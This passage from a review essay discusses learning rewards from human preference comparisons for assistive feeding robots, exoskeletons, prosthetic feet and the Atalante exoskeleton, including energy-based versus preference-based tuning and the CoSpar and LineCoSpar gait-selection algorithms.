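Tien and colleagues tried to prevent these failures by penalising the policy for leaving the training data, but its behaviour became even worse. They trained a classifier to distinguish the situations in the comparisons from those the policy had visited, used its output to estimate how far the policy had strayed, and subtracted a multiple of that estimate from the reward. None of the multiples they tried, from 0.01 to 10, helped. The classifier stayed fixed while the policy changed, so the policy could exploit the classifier's errors as well as those in the learned reward.

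Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, retrain the classifier again and again as the policy learns. They start from an existing "base" policy, on whose behaviour the proxy and the true reward are correlated with strength r, and prove a lower bound on what a new policy gains:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × D))

Both gains are in standard deviations, measured on the base policy's behaviour. D measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the base policy's. D is 1 if the new policy spends all its time in situations that took up half the base policy's time, and 99 if those situations took up only 1%.

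Suppose r is 0.9 and the proxy improves by 2 standard deviations. With D at 1, the square root is 0.44, so the true reward must improve by at least (2 − 0.44) / 0.9, or about 1.7. With D at 99, the square root is 4.3 and the bound falls to about −2.6, so the same gain in the proxy no longer rules out a fall in the true reward. The bound does not apply if the policy goes somewhere the base policy never went.

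In a simulated insulin controller, Laidlaw and colleagues used a proxy that put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. The base policy scored −72.6 on the true reward (in thousands). Optimising the proxy without the penalty lowered this to −599, while optimising it with the best version of the penalty raised it to −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. The penalty also worked in simulations of traffic and lockdown policy and in a small grid world. This is good evidence that such a penalty can work, even though Tien and colleagues' version failed, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not test theirs on feeding or scratching.

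For assistive robots, the penalty discourages unusual behaviour even when the user needs it. Someone who can only take food from the side of the mouth needs a robot to do what the base policy rarely did. If the base policy came from feeding people with different needs, the penalty would push the robot back toward meeting those needs instead.

### Asking about the new behaviour

One comparison between a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head would contradict the signed-position reward, but the user never gets that question if all the comparisons come before training. Tien and colleagues therefore ran a preliminary test in which questions continued during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 attempts by the latest policy, compared them with one another and with older attempts, and updated the reward and the policy. Accuracy on new pairs remained very high, but behaviour remained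 poor. They do not explain why, so it is unclear whether the updates were too small or whether each correction led the policy to a new mistake.

A learned reward may be bad even when repeated questions produce a good policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated running robot and its reward together, then froze the reward and used it to train a second robot from scratch. The longer the first robot trained between rounds of questions, the better it ran and the worse the second one did. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons had come to show almost only good running, and so gave little information about how to score a beginner's clumsy attempts. This would matter to someone who replaces her robot arm and wants the new one to learn from the reward fitted to her choices. In a small grid world, averaging five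 reward networks removed the problem, apparently because the networks rarely made the same overestimate.

A more targeted approach corrects a reward that someone has already written. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, train a policy on the hand-written reward, ask the user to compare its behaviour with that of an ordinary reference policy, and learn a correction to add to the reward. They then retrain and repeat the process. When the user's answer contradicts the reward, the method could either raise the score of the preferred attempt or lower the score of the other. At first it favours lowering, on the assumption that most bad rewards overvalue something. In the feeding example, this would reduce the score for the space behind the head and leave the score for ordinary spoonfuls unchanged.

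Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the method matched or beat every alternative they tried on standard problems with flawed rewards, and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The method should suit care robots, which usually start with a hand-written reward. But a computer supplied the comparisons in this study too.

Other researchers choose the questions more carefully. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid tasks designed to mislead reward learning. In one, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. Since good attempts stop at the goal, a learned reward may come to value still water anywhere. Their method picks the attempt that should teach the network most and finds its place in a full ranking of earlier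 attempts, so each answer implies the answers to many other comparisons.

In a task with lava to avoid, this roughly doubled the average score of ordinary preference learning, from 8.7 to 17.7. Ordinary learning often fell into the trap completely in some of its five runs and avoided it in others, a pattern the averages don't show. Chen and colleagues describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong. A full ranking is also sensitive to wrong answers.

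*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers cases where a person has shown the robot what to do but paid too little attention to one aspect, such as how close a mug of coffee comes to her body. The robot discards what it inferred about that aspect from the demonstrations and asks about pairs of movements that differ in it. It can also tell the person which aspect to watch. In simulation, after five questions, the corrected starting point gave a reward 13% better on average than a standard method of choosing questions.

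Twelve people (average age 24) then answered ten questions per task. Both the corrected starting point and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward. However, the study gave participants the goals to pursue and gave the robot the aspect in doubt, so it tested whether people can convey a given reward, not whether the robot can discover their own. In the simulations, the explanations sometimes helped early and hurt later. Someone who attends only to the distance from her body doesn't show how much of that distance she would trade to keep a mug upright, and one participant said they preferred to balance the goals. The robot also started with a correct list of candidate features, including distance instead of signed position, so the spoon's error could not have arisen.

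### Asking for a reason

The reason for a choice can carry more information than the choice itself, which carries at most one bit. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) reproduced the confusion with a simulated arm that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red. A reward network using camera images judged 83% of new pairs correctly. When the researchers swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 17%, far worse than guessing, because it had learned to favour red.

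They then attached a reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the network's internal description of an attempt, and training fits the choice using only the part of the description along that direction. After training on four tasks, the network judged 96% of the colour-swapped pairs correctly, against 53% for a network trained on the same choices without reasons. In a version without images, giving reasons for only a quarter of the choices still gave 78%, compared with 82% when every choice had one and 54% for ordinary single-task learning. A computer program generated both the choices and the reasons.

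Users' reasons for their preferences would probably help with some of the care failures and not others. "Because the food stayed on the spoon" might stop a network from relying on joint angles, as long as it has some input that reflects the food. "Because the spoon was closer to my mouth" would not correct a reward's use of signed position. It names the right feature, but if both spoons are in front of the user's face, the correct reward and the faulty one rank them the same way. She would need to see a spoon go past her mouth for her answer to distinguish the two rewards.

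### Answers from real people

In Tien and colleagues' study, a computer labelled every comparison and no disabled person took part. Their success figures measure how well a policy scores on the simulator's reward, so any gap between that reward and what a person wants is in addition to the gap they found.

The amount of data is also unrealistic. At 20 seconds per attempt, watching both attempts in all 52,326 pairs would take about 580 hours. If a person always answered consistently, roughly 2,400 comparisons would be enough to rank the 324 attempts and infer the remaining answers, but watching those would still take about 27 hours.

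Real people's answers can mislead in ways the four imperfect users did not cover. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) shows that people's feedback reflects their beliefs about how the world works as well as what they want. Someone might reject a fast spoon because she expects the food to fall off. If the food would stay on, a standard method would wrongly infer that she dislikes speed, and more answers from her would only reinforce the error.

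Safety also limits which movements people can judge. Merker and colleagues showed participants computer renderings because running arbitrary movements on a real arm is dangerous. A safety filter would remove the danger, but participants would then see only acceptable movements, and rewards fitted to such data overrate the behaviour that people reject. Videos of simulated attempts let a user safely judge an attempt that puts the spoon behind her head, although she cannot feel the spoon's pressure on her lips. An exoskeleton wearer has to walk in a gait to feel it, so researchers can ask only about gaits that are safe to try.

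## Exoskeletons and prostheses: energy saved versus what the wearer prefers

Researchers can ask an exoskeleton wearer only about gaits she has tried, but they can measure her body the whole time she walks. They have usually measured how much energy she uses.

A powered exoskeleton pushes on a joint once or twice per stride. For an ankle device, four numbers often describe the push: the peak torque (turning force, in newton metres), when in the stride the peak comes, and how long the torque takes to rise and to fall. Human-in-the-loop optimisation searches for the values that give one wearer the best score. If the score is metabolic cost, the best values are those at which the wearer uses the least energy.

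### Measuring energy through a mask

The wearer walks on a treadmill in a mask that records the oxygen she breathes in and the carbon dioxide she breathes out. A standard equation converts these measurements into watts. Researchers then subtract the value for standing still and divide by body mass, which gives roughly 3 to 4 W/kg for ordinary walking in an exoskeleton.

Changes in breathing lag behind changes in the muscles' energy use, with a time constant of 42 seconds according to *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?* (Medrano, Thomas and Rouse, 2022). About 63% of the effect of a new setting therefore shows in the breath after 42 seconds, and about 94% after two minutes. Measurements of single breaths are also noisy. Most teams have the wearer walk for two minutes per setting, fit a curve to the breath data and estimate the level at which it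 would flatten out. Estimates of the remaining error range from 2% to 4%.

Zhang and colleagues (2017) used the method to tune a device that assisted one ankle and had four adjustable parameters. An algorithm proposed eight settings, the wearer walked for two minutes in each, and the algorithm drew the next eight from around those that had used the least energy. After four rounds, or 64 minutes of walking, the search had converged for nine of 11 people. Energy use fell by 24% on average, with a range of 14% to 42%, and the optimised settings outperformed a hand-tuned one. Welker, Voloshina and colleagues (2021) modelled their work in *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* on this experiment.

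Welker and colleagues tested the two-minute estimate by having one prosthesis user walk for ten minutes in each setting. The early estimate and the final measurement gave the same best setting in only half the rounds.

Medrano and colleagues attribute the popularity of metabolic cost partly to convenience, since laboratories can measure it objectively more easily than comfort or stability. Another argument is biological: people naturally choose step widths that keep their energy use low, so one might expect them to like an exoskeleton setting that does the same.

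### How large a saving people notice

Medrano and colleagues fitted ten nondisabled people, average age 22.5, with an exoskeleton on each ankle to find out what wearers can feel. Every two minutes, the researchers changed the torque at random and asked participants whether their exertion was higher than at the previous setting. Most participants gave about 100 answers over three or four days.

The team fitted each person's answers with an S-shaped curve like the one in the Bradley–Terry model, plus a 2% allowance for slips. For the average threshold they report, the curve works out as

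P(correct) = 0.02 + 0.96 / (1 + exp(−0.051 × d))

where d is the difference in energy use between the two settings, in per cent.

| Difference in energy use | Chance of judging it correctly |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 9.6% (mean saving in a decade of studies) | 61% |
| 14% (typical of the best devices) | 66% |
| 22.7% | 75% |

The threshold for noticing a difference in energy use is conventionally the size at which people judge it correctly 75% of the time. It averaged 22.7% across the ten participants and ranged from 6.4% to 69.9%. Three of them would probably notice a typical saving of 9.6%. For a 70 kg person walking at 3.5 W/kg, that saving is about 24 watts, or 20 kilocalories an hour, which is perhaps a quarter of the energy in a slice of bread.

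Elliott Rouse, the study's senior researcher, argues in ASME's *Personalizing Assistance for Exoskeletons Matches User Need* that people probably won't experience a benefit they can't perceive. That conclusion may be premature, because the test used two-minute bouts and people might notice a small saving only as less tiredness at the end of an afternoon. People's bodies also respond to differences they cannot report. In earlier experiments, walkers shifted their gait to save around 5% of their energy. A saving that the study's ten fit young adults couldn't feel might also be valuable to someone who is exhausted by a short walk.

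### Preference and energy at the hip

If people can barely feel typical energy savings, their preferences should follow those savings only loosely. Young, Foss and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans*, tested this with ten nondisabled people, average age about 21, and a hip exoskeleton driven by compressed air. The device could help swing the leg forward (flexion) or drive it back (extension), in a burst lasting a quarter of the stride. Participants walked for ten minutes in each condition, which included four start times for each kind of help and one condition with the device unpowered. At each change, they indicated with a head movement whether they preferred the new condition to the previous one.

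Preference did not correspond to energy saved (p = 0.752). Nine of the ten wearers preferred help with flexion, although help with extension tended to save more energy. In the individual results, the best extension timing saved more energy than the best flexion timing for six of the ten, so at least five people preferred the kind of help that, at its best, saved them less.

Part of the explanation is that the settings differed so little in energy use. Averaged over the ten walkers, energy use ranged from 3.80 to 3.99 W/kg across the eight powered settings, a spread of 5%. According to Medrano and colleagues' curve, people judge a difference of that size correctly 56% of the time. Each walker also made only eight comparisons, so a weak preference for settings that used less energy could easily stay hidden in the data. The preference for flexion is harder to dismiss because it was so consistent.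 Walkers liked something about flexion assistance that had little to do with how much energy it saved them.

Wearers can also prefer the controller that saves them more energy. In *A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control*, Young, Gannon and Ferris (2017) compared two hip exoskeleton controllers on ten nondisabled people. One imitated the usual torque of a human hip, and the other pushed in proportion to electrical signals from the wearer's muscles. Compared with the unpowered device, the torque controller cut energy use by 7%, while the muscle-signal controller cut it by 13% and was preferred by more people. Wearers probably couldn't feel a difference of six percentage points in energy use, so they may have liked the muscle-signal controller because the push followed their own effort.

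### Wearers who set the device themselves

Young and colleagues concluded that user feedback is a poor way to find the most efficient timing. That is fair if efficiency is the goal, but it leaves open whether preferences are steady enough to be a goal themselves.

In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) gave 24 nondisabled people, half new to the technology and half familiar with it, direct control of a pair of ankle exoskeletons. While walking, each person touched points on a blank tablet grid. One direction changed the size of the torque and the other its timing, but nobody told the participants that. According to Newman (2022), in *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings*, newcomers settled on a setting in about one minute and 45 seconds on average, and people found their preferences reliably by feel alone.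 Height and weight, which experts often use to tune such devices, had no effect on what people chose.

Newcomers wanted more assistance as the experiment went on, and the experienced group wanted much more than the newcomers. A setting fitted on someone's first day may therefore be too weak later, and a reward learned from first-day choices would also become outdated. Ingraham and colleagues did not measure energy use, but in Newman's interview they name its link to preferred assistance as something to study next.

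Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, measured both energy savings and wearer preference. Eleven people without gait impairments, average age 22.8, wore a hip exoskeleton for the first time and walked on a treadmill at 1.25 m/s. Its peak torque stayed at 12 newton metres, about 17% of the hip's own peak torque. Wearers could change the timing of the assistance through four parameters, each marking a moment in the stride. They used a thumbstick to select a parameter and shift it, watched the new torque curve on a monitor, and clicked to feel it. They stopped when they felt they had found their preference.

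This took 10.9 minutes on average and at most 16.2. The typical participant tried about 30 settings for about 19 seconds each, though one tried 111 settings for 6.4 seconds each. After 19 seconds, only about 36% of a change in energy use shows up in the breath, so measuring it with a mask would have been too slow. Earlier searches based on energy use took about four times as long to tune two parameters and about twice as long to tune four.

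With the chosen settings, walking took 16.6% less energy than with the exoskeleton inactive, and every participant saved at least 12%. Allowing for the device's weight of about 3 kg, the team estimates a saving of 13.1% compared with walking without it, which is in the middle of the range for hip exoskeletons.

The choices varied by up to 22.5% of the stride for a single timing. In a study of paired choices at the ankle, however, Rouse found that almost everyone wanted the same timing. The averages are easier to interpret when compared with everyone's starting setting and with the result of an earlier study that optimised a hip device for energy.

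| Timing, as % of stride after the heel lands | Starting value | Average choice | Energy-optimised average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push changes from forward to backward | 95 | 95.3 | 92.2 |
| Backward push peaks | 25 | 20.0 | 10.2 |
| Push changes from backward to forward | 50 | 44.2 | 32.6 |
| Forward push peaks | 70 | 68.1 | 65.9 |

Schäfer and colleagues interpret this as wearers moving towards efficient timings. In the last three rows, though, the average choice is also closer to the starting value than to the energy-optimised one. Some people moved a timing in only one direction from the start, and the average participant explored between 11% and 16% of the stride for each timing. They could prefer only what they had tried. The team thinks the starting values caused little bias because people chose such different timings, but it recommends random starting points for future studies.

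### The case for preference as an objective, and its gaps

The clearest argument for letting wearers tune their own devices is speed. A frail person can realistically spend eleven minutes with a thumbstick, but often not an hour or more in a mask. Wearers can also retune when their preferences change, and they can consider comfort, stability and effort together. Even an engineer who could measure all three would not know how to weight them in a single score.

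After the tuning, the team in the 2026 study also shifted each timing by 4% and 8% of the stride in both directions and measured energy use again. None of the four timings had a significant effect, and in 14 of the 16 variations the saving stayed within five percentage points of the original. If energy use is that flat around the preferred setting, a designer can follow the wearer's preferences there and lose almost none of the energy saving.

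But the same flatness weakens the claim that tuning produced the saving. The average choice differed from the starting value by less than 6% of the stride on every timing, and nobody measured energy use at the starting setting. Wearers might have saved nearly as much by keeping that setting. Participants who moved far from it, or changed several timings together, might have gained more than the average suggests, so a measured comparison with the starting setting would have been useful.

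The instructions also limit what the study shows about preference. The team asked participants to find their preferred setting "that reduces walking effort", so someone who would have liked a gentler or steadier push was looking for lower effort instead. The result shows that people can find energy-saving timings by feel when asked to, even though the average person would judge a difference of 16.6% correctly only about 69% of the time. It is weaker evidence of what they would choose for everyday walking.

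Participants also reported a weaker sense of agency with the assistance they had chosen. After tuning, they walked for one minute with the device inactive and one minute with their chosen assistance, without knowing what the device would do, and rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movements of the exoskeleton". The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.80 with the device inactive and 0.49 with the assistance. Ten of the 11 participants scored lower with the assistance. The researchers had expected only a slight drop. In an earlier experiment on reaching, a machine's help had lowered the score by 0.08 when it was correct and by 0.20 when it was wrong.

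People who had chosen every timing themselves still felt much less in control of their own legs than when the exoskeleton was inactive. That is a hard comparison for any active device, because an inactive exoskeleton simply follows the legs. In Yang and colleagues' survey, a household robot that the user had taught seemed to preserve more agency than one with a factory program, but choosing a setting in advance is different from controlling a movement as it happens. The exoskeleton study did not include assistance that someone else had chosen, so it can't show whether self-tuning reduced the loss of control. It does show that a person's preferred setting can leave her feeling less in control, which she may care about.

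Schäfer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with the wearer quickly finding a preferred region and a short measured search refining it. But all their participants were young people who walked well without help. For someone with weak hips, the preferred and energy-saving regions could be further apart or closer together, and these data don't show which.

### Adding speed to the score

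Optimising an exoskeleton for one measure can worsen another. In an earlier study that tuned exoskeletons for speed alone, the energy used in walking ranged from 31% below normal to 78% above it. Lakmazaheri, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy*, therefore tried to improve both speed and energy use in adults over 65. Older people tend to walk more slowly and to use about 20% more energy doing so.

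Their cost function, which the search tries to make as small as possible, is

cost = (T / T₀)² + (E / E₀)²

T is the time the person takes to cover a fixed distance, E is the energy she uses per second, and T₀ and E₀ are her values in ordinary shoes on the first day. Walking in those shoes therefore has a cost of 1 + 1 = 2.

| Change from ordinary shoes | T / T₀ | E / E₀ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
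| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| 10% less time | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.81 |
| 10% less energy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.81 |
| 20% less energy | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.64 |
| 10% less of both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.62 |
| 10% less time, 10% more energy | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.02 |

Because the terms are squared, a 10% cut in both scores slightly better than a 20% cut in energy alone, and cutting one by 10% while raising the other by 10% scores slightly worse than doing nothing. In a plain sum, the options in each comparison would score the same. The two terms also conflict, because a person who walks faster normally burns more energy every second.

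Lakmazaheri and colleagues gave time and energy equal weight because they expected people to want balanced gains, but they say nobody knows how much importance older adults place on each. The weights can change which setting the search picks. Suppose setting A cuts walking time by 15% and leaves energy unchanged, while setting B cuts energy by 20% at the same speed. With equal weights, the cost function is 1.72 for A and 1.64 for B, so the search picks B. Doubling the weight on time gives 2.45 for A and 2.64 for B, so the search picks A. The choice reverses once the weight on time is more than about 1.3 times the weight on energy. A woman who has to cross a wide road before the lights change would probably want A, and one who tires halfway to the bus stop would want B.

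Ten healthy adults, with an average age of 72 and no existing orthopaedic or cardiovascular conditions, walked on a treadmill that adjusted to their own pace. The team told them to walk as they would while browsing in a mall. Speed is therefore an unusual measurement here, because the pace each person chose partly reflects what she found comfortable. Participants could also skip any setting that felt bad, and the search never went far beyond the torque they had tolerated. But the team did not ask them which settings they preferred.

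The search tested 96 settings over 192 minutes of walking, spread across four days. With the resulting torque, people walked 8% faster and used 19% less energy than with the exoskeleton applying no torque, which gives a cost of roughly 0.93 + 0.76 = 1.69. Eight of the ten participants improved on both measures. Compared with walking in ordinary shoes, they were 3.6% faster and used 12.7% less energy, but neither difference was statistically significant. Lakmazaheri and colleagues caution against using the comparison with shoes to predict the benefit of a portable device, because their laboratory version had its own weight and cables.

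On average, the optimised settings were close to a generic one from earlier studies of younger people, though they varied between individuals. The team left the generic setting out of the final tests to spare participants more walking, so it is unclear how much of the benefit required four days of searching.

### Prosthetic feet

The choice of objective matters more to a prosthesis wearer, because she usually cannot walk without the device. Welker and colleagues applied the method that had worked for exoskeletons to a prosthetic ankle and foot driven through cables by motors beside the treadmill. Five people with one leg amputated below the knee took part, some in several trials. The table gives energy use in W/kg for the optimised setting, a generic setting taken from earlier work and adjusted for the person, and the person's own unpowered prosthesis.

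| What the search adjusted | Person | Generic | Optimised | Own prosthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffness and push of the heel | 1 | 3.70 | 3.57 | 3.21 |
| Imitation of muscle and tendon | 2 | 2.77 | 2.81 | 2.49 |
| Sideways balance correction | 3 | 2.48 | 2.45 | 2.30 |
| Sideways balance correction | 4 | 1.54 | 1.68 | 1.54 |
| Timed push, five numbers | 1 | 3.38 | 3.28 | 2.83 |
| Timed push, four numbers | 1 | 3.07 | 3.23 | 3.40 |
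| Timed push, four numbers | 5 | 4.12 | 4.14 | 3.67 |
| Timed push, ten minutes per setting | 2 | 3.03 | 3.25 | 2.61 |

Optimisation lowered energy use in three of the eight cases and raised it in the other five. The largest reduction was 3.5%, and the measurement error is 2–3%. People's own prostheses did best in six cases and tied for best in a seventh. In the five-parameter trial, the search cut the motor's push almost to zero, so the powered foot behaved like an ordinary spring.

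Welker and colleagues doubt that the control methods were to blame, since they had tried very different ones, and suspect the difference lies in the wearers. An exoskeleton wearer feels the push at her ankle and can adjust her muscles to use it, while a person with an amputation senses the foot only through the socket and the joints above. People with amputations may also have priorities other than saving energy. They fall more often than others and name socket discomfort as a major problem, so they may accept using more energy to feel stable. They had also walked on their own prostheses for years, usually after training with a therapist, but had spent only a few hours on the laboratory foot. With one or two people per method, the trials can't distinguish between these explanations.

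Walking unevenly on a prosthesis also wears out the joints of the other leg over the years. Users need to avoid this damage, but energy use would not reflect it, and a user's choice between two settings she has tried for a few minutes probably wouldn't either.

### Prosthetic knees and the average walker

Reward designs for powered prosthetic knees usually use a different proxy. These knees have many settings that control how stiffly they resist bending and how they swing through, and a specialist normally adjusts them by hand. Some researchers have instead used reinforcement learning to adjust the settings while the person walks. The algorithm's penalty grows with the gap between the prosthetic knee's angle and the average knee angle of nondisabled walkers.

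Knee motion is easier to measure than breathing because the prosthetic knee's own sensors record it at every step, without a mask or a two-minute wait. But the target it is scored against may not suit the user. If nondisabled people bend the knee to about 60 degrees as the leg swings and a user feels safest at 50, the algorithm will push her towards 60 and count the change as an improvement. A knee that moves like the average one gets a perfect score even if it makes the socket hurt.

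The evidence that imitating a typical body helps is mixed at best. In Young, Gannon and Ferris's comparison, the controller that copied normal hip torque saved less energy than the one that followed the wearer's muscles. In Welker and colleagues' trials, the user spent 11% more energy with the generic setting for the muscle-and-tendon method, the one known to mimic natural ankle torque best, than with his own prosthesis. This result comes from one person and one ankle, so it shows little about knees, but it does not support the assumption that users need normal motion.

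### Asking prosthesis users

Because it is hard to write an objective for prostheses and exoskeletons, *A Sample-Efficient Black-Box Optimizer to Train Policies for Human-in-the-Loop Systems* (Thatte, Duan and Geyer, 2017) proposes an algorithm that learns from users' stated preferences instead. Welker and colleagues tried two simple ways of asking users what they prefer, with discouraging results.

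In the first, the researchers adjusted the foot while each of two men walked and described what he liked. Both men used more energy with the resulting settings than with the generic setting, the energy-optimised setting or their own prostheses. The extra energy would not count against the chosen settings if the men liked them, but when they walked in the settings again without knowing which was which, one man said his chosen setting had "definitely not enough push-off" and the energy-optimised one had a "perfect amount".

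The second version optimised comfort instead of energy. One man walked in each setting for 23 seconds and said whether it was better or worse than the one before. The algorithm turned his answers into scores and used them to choose the next batch of settings. At the end he compared three settings, which he could request in any order. He ranked the search's starting setting first, calling it "just right", and the optimised setting last, calling it "too passive".

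The search had used his answers but still moved away from what he liked. This may have been noise, since he compared each setting only with its neighbour in the sequence, or he may have grown used to the foot and changed his mind. The short trials are another possible cause. He had earlier tuned a setting by conversation that was comfortable from the start but, in his words, "didn't feel good later". Twenty-three seconds is long enough for a first impression of a foot, but he couldn't find out whether it still felt right at the end of a day, because the cables kept the device in the laboratory.

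## The Atalante exoskeleton: learning a gait from pairwise choices

Atalante, from the French company Wandercraft, moves the legs of people who cannot walk, whereas hip and ankle exoskeletons add force to legs that can. It has 12 motorised joints, three at each hip, one at each knee and two at each ankle, and it balances without crutches. *Feedback Control of an Exoskeleton for Paraplegics* (2018) describes it as the first device to let people with paraplegia, or paralysis of the legs, walk dynamically with their hands free. In dynamic walking, the body tips forward and the next step catches it. Atalante reached only about 0.1 m/s in early tests.

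Metabolic cost is a poor measure of how well this device serves its wearer, because the wearer does not have to put any effort into walking. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) recorded it anyway, using a breathing mask, in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* and found the data "uninformative of user preferences". They knew of no other measurement with an established link to comfort.

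Engineers still need a cost function to make Atalante walk. A computer searches for joint movements that minimise this function, repeat stably from step to step, and meet constraints such as a given step length. For walking robots the function is often the mechanical cost of transport, which measures how much energy the motors use to cover a distance. The search takes time, so the engineers run it in advance for many combinations of step length, duration and other parameters, and store the results in a gait library. An operator can then pick a gait immediately, but has no rule for picking a comfortable one. Asking the wearer solves only this last problem, because she can't choose a comfortable gait that the search never produced.

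### How CoSpar picks the next gait

The team's first algorithm, CoSpar, assumes that each gait has a hidden utility, a number that is higher for gaits the wearer likes more. It estimates these utilities with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each gait an estimate and a margin of uncertainty. The model assumes that similar gaits have similar utilities. In an experiment on step length, the assumed correlation between utilities was about 0.61 for steps 3 cm apart and about 0.14 for steps 6 cm apart. An answer about a 12 cm step therefore shifts the estimate for a 13 cm step almost as much as the estimate for 12 cm, but barely affects the estimate for 18 cm.

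Each round has five steps:

1. The computer draws one complete set of utilities at random from the model, so that likelier sets come up more often.
2. It finds the gait with the highest utility in that set, and the exoskeleton walks it.
3. The wearer says whether she liked this gait more or less than the one before, or has no preference.
4. She can also suggest a change, such as a longer step.
5. The computer updates the model with her answers.

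The random draw, called Thompson sampling, stops the search from settling too early. Suppose the model estimates the utility of a 13 cm step at 1.2, give or take 0.2, and that of an untried 17 cm step at 0.5, give or take 1.0. A search that always chose the highest estimate would never try 17 cm. With random draws, treating the two as independent, 17 cm gets the higher value about one time in four. If the wearer tries it and dislikes it, its estimate falls and becomes less uncertain, so it rarely gets the higher value in later draws.

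This also gives some protection against reward misidentification, such as the learned feeding reward that favoured a spoon behind the head. CoSpar tends to pick gaits whose utility its model overestimates, so the wearer can soon reject them. Trying such gaits on a person is acceptable only because they all come from a library of stable ones.

### Suggested improvements

The suggestion in step 4, called coactive feedback, is more informative than a comparison because it gives a direction. In the step-length experiment, a wearer could ask for a longer or shorter step, a change of 2 cm (20% of the range), or a slightly longer or shorter one, a change of 1 cm. If she walked with a 13 cm step and asked for a longer one, the computer recorded that she preferred 15 cm to 13 cm.

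She had not felt the 15 cm step, though. *POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022), which presents a free software toolbox combining the team's algorithms, gives the example of a wearer who asks for a faster gait and then finds faster gaits uncomfortable. It therefore recommends treating suggestions as less reliable than comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, this is done by dividing the difference in utility by a constant, c, which is larger for less reliable answers. If one gait's utility is higher by 2, the wearer should prefer it about 88% of the time when c is 1 and 73% when c is 2. Using a larger c for suggestions reduces how much a misguided request distorts the model. In simulations, suggestions improved learning in every setting the team tried.

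Three nondisabled people tested CoSpar on step length, with 15 options between 8 and 18 cm. They decided when to end each trial and compared each gait only with the previous one, because people had trouble remembering more than two. After 20 trials, each person walked with the model's best step length, its worst and one in between, without knowing which was which. All three ranked them in the model's order. Random rankings would match for all three once in 216 times, but the test was easy because it included the model's best and worst step lengths. One of the three also tuned step length together with duration, and then with width, and again ranked the gaits consistently with the model.

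### Searching one line at a time

Walking involves more than two settings, and CoSpar's calculations grow quickly with each one. Six settings with ten values each give a million gaits, and CoSpar tracks how every gait relates to every other. It therefore has to update a trillion entries while the user waits in the exoskeleton. The delay was already inconvenient with four settings, and the calculation was impractical with five or more.

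*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced LineCoSpar, an algorithm that deals with this by searching along lines. Each round, it starts from the gait with the highest estimated utility and draws a line through it in a random direction. It then considers only points on that line and gaits that already have feedback, and otherwise works much as CoSpar does. Moving along a line usually changes all six settings together, for instance to a longer step with a slower pace and slightly less sway. With ten points on each line, round 30 involves at most 10 + 2 × 29 = 68 gaits instead of a million.

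The six settings were step length, step duration, step width, step height, and the sideways and forward tilt of the pelvis. Six nondisabled volunteers who had never worn an exoskeleton each walked for about an hour after an hour of setup. They started and stopped the device themselves and could repeat a gait before answering. Each person did 30 trials, which gave at most 29 comparisons and 30 suggestions. Six more trials followed unannounced, in which the wearer compared the model's best gait with four random ones.

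| Person | Height (m) | Learned step length (cm) | Learned step duration (s) | Hidden comparisons won by the model's gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.85 | 8.4 | 0.94 | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 13.6 | 1.04 | 4 of 4 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 13.7 | 0.92 | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 12.7 | 0.99 | 1 of 4 |
| 5 | 1.63 | 16.1 | 1.05 | 4 of 4 |
| 6 | 1.66 | 17.7 | 1.11 | 4 of 4 |

The model's gait won 20 of the 24 comparisons, which would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. For person 4 the model did no better than guessing, and we can't tell from the data whether the search failed or that person's answers were inconsistent.

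The two tallest people ended up with the two shortest steps, whereas a designer working from body size would probably have chosen the opposite. They were also the only two whose hidden comparisons contradicted the model, so their short steps may be the model's error.

Beating a random gait is also a weak test, because a skilled operator could probably choose settings that beat a typical gait from the library too. Maegan Tucker, who led much of this work, compared the algorithm with an expert in her doctoral thesis, Tucker (2023), *Enabling Robust and User-Customized Bipedal Locomotion on Lower-Body Assistive Devices*. The task was turning on the spot, with one nondisabled wearer and six settings that allowed 275,400 combinations. After 100 rounds, the algorithm chose a turn of 20 degrees with steps of 0.90 and 0.875 seconds. An expert who had tuned the same manoeuvre by hand for about two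 months had chosen 22.5 degrees and steps of 0.92 and 0.86 seconds. The two turns differed in how high the feet lifted and how far the body leaned, but the expert judged them comparable. The method seems to save a great deal of an expert's time, although this was one person and one manoeuvre.

### The formula behind the choices

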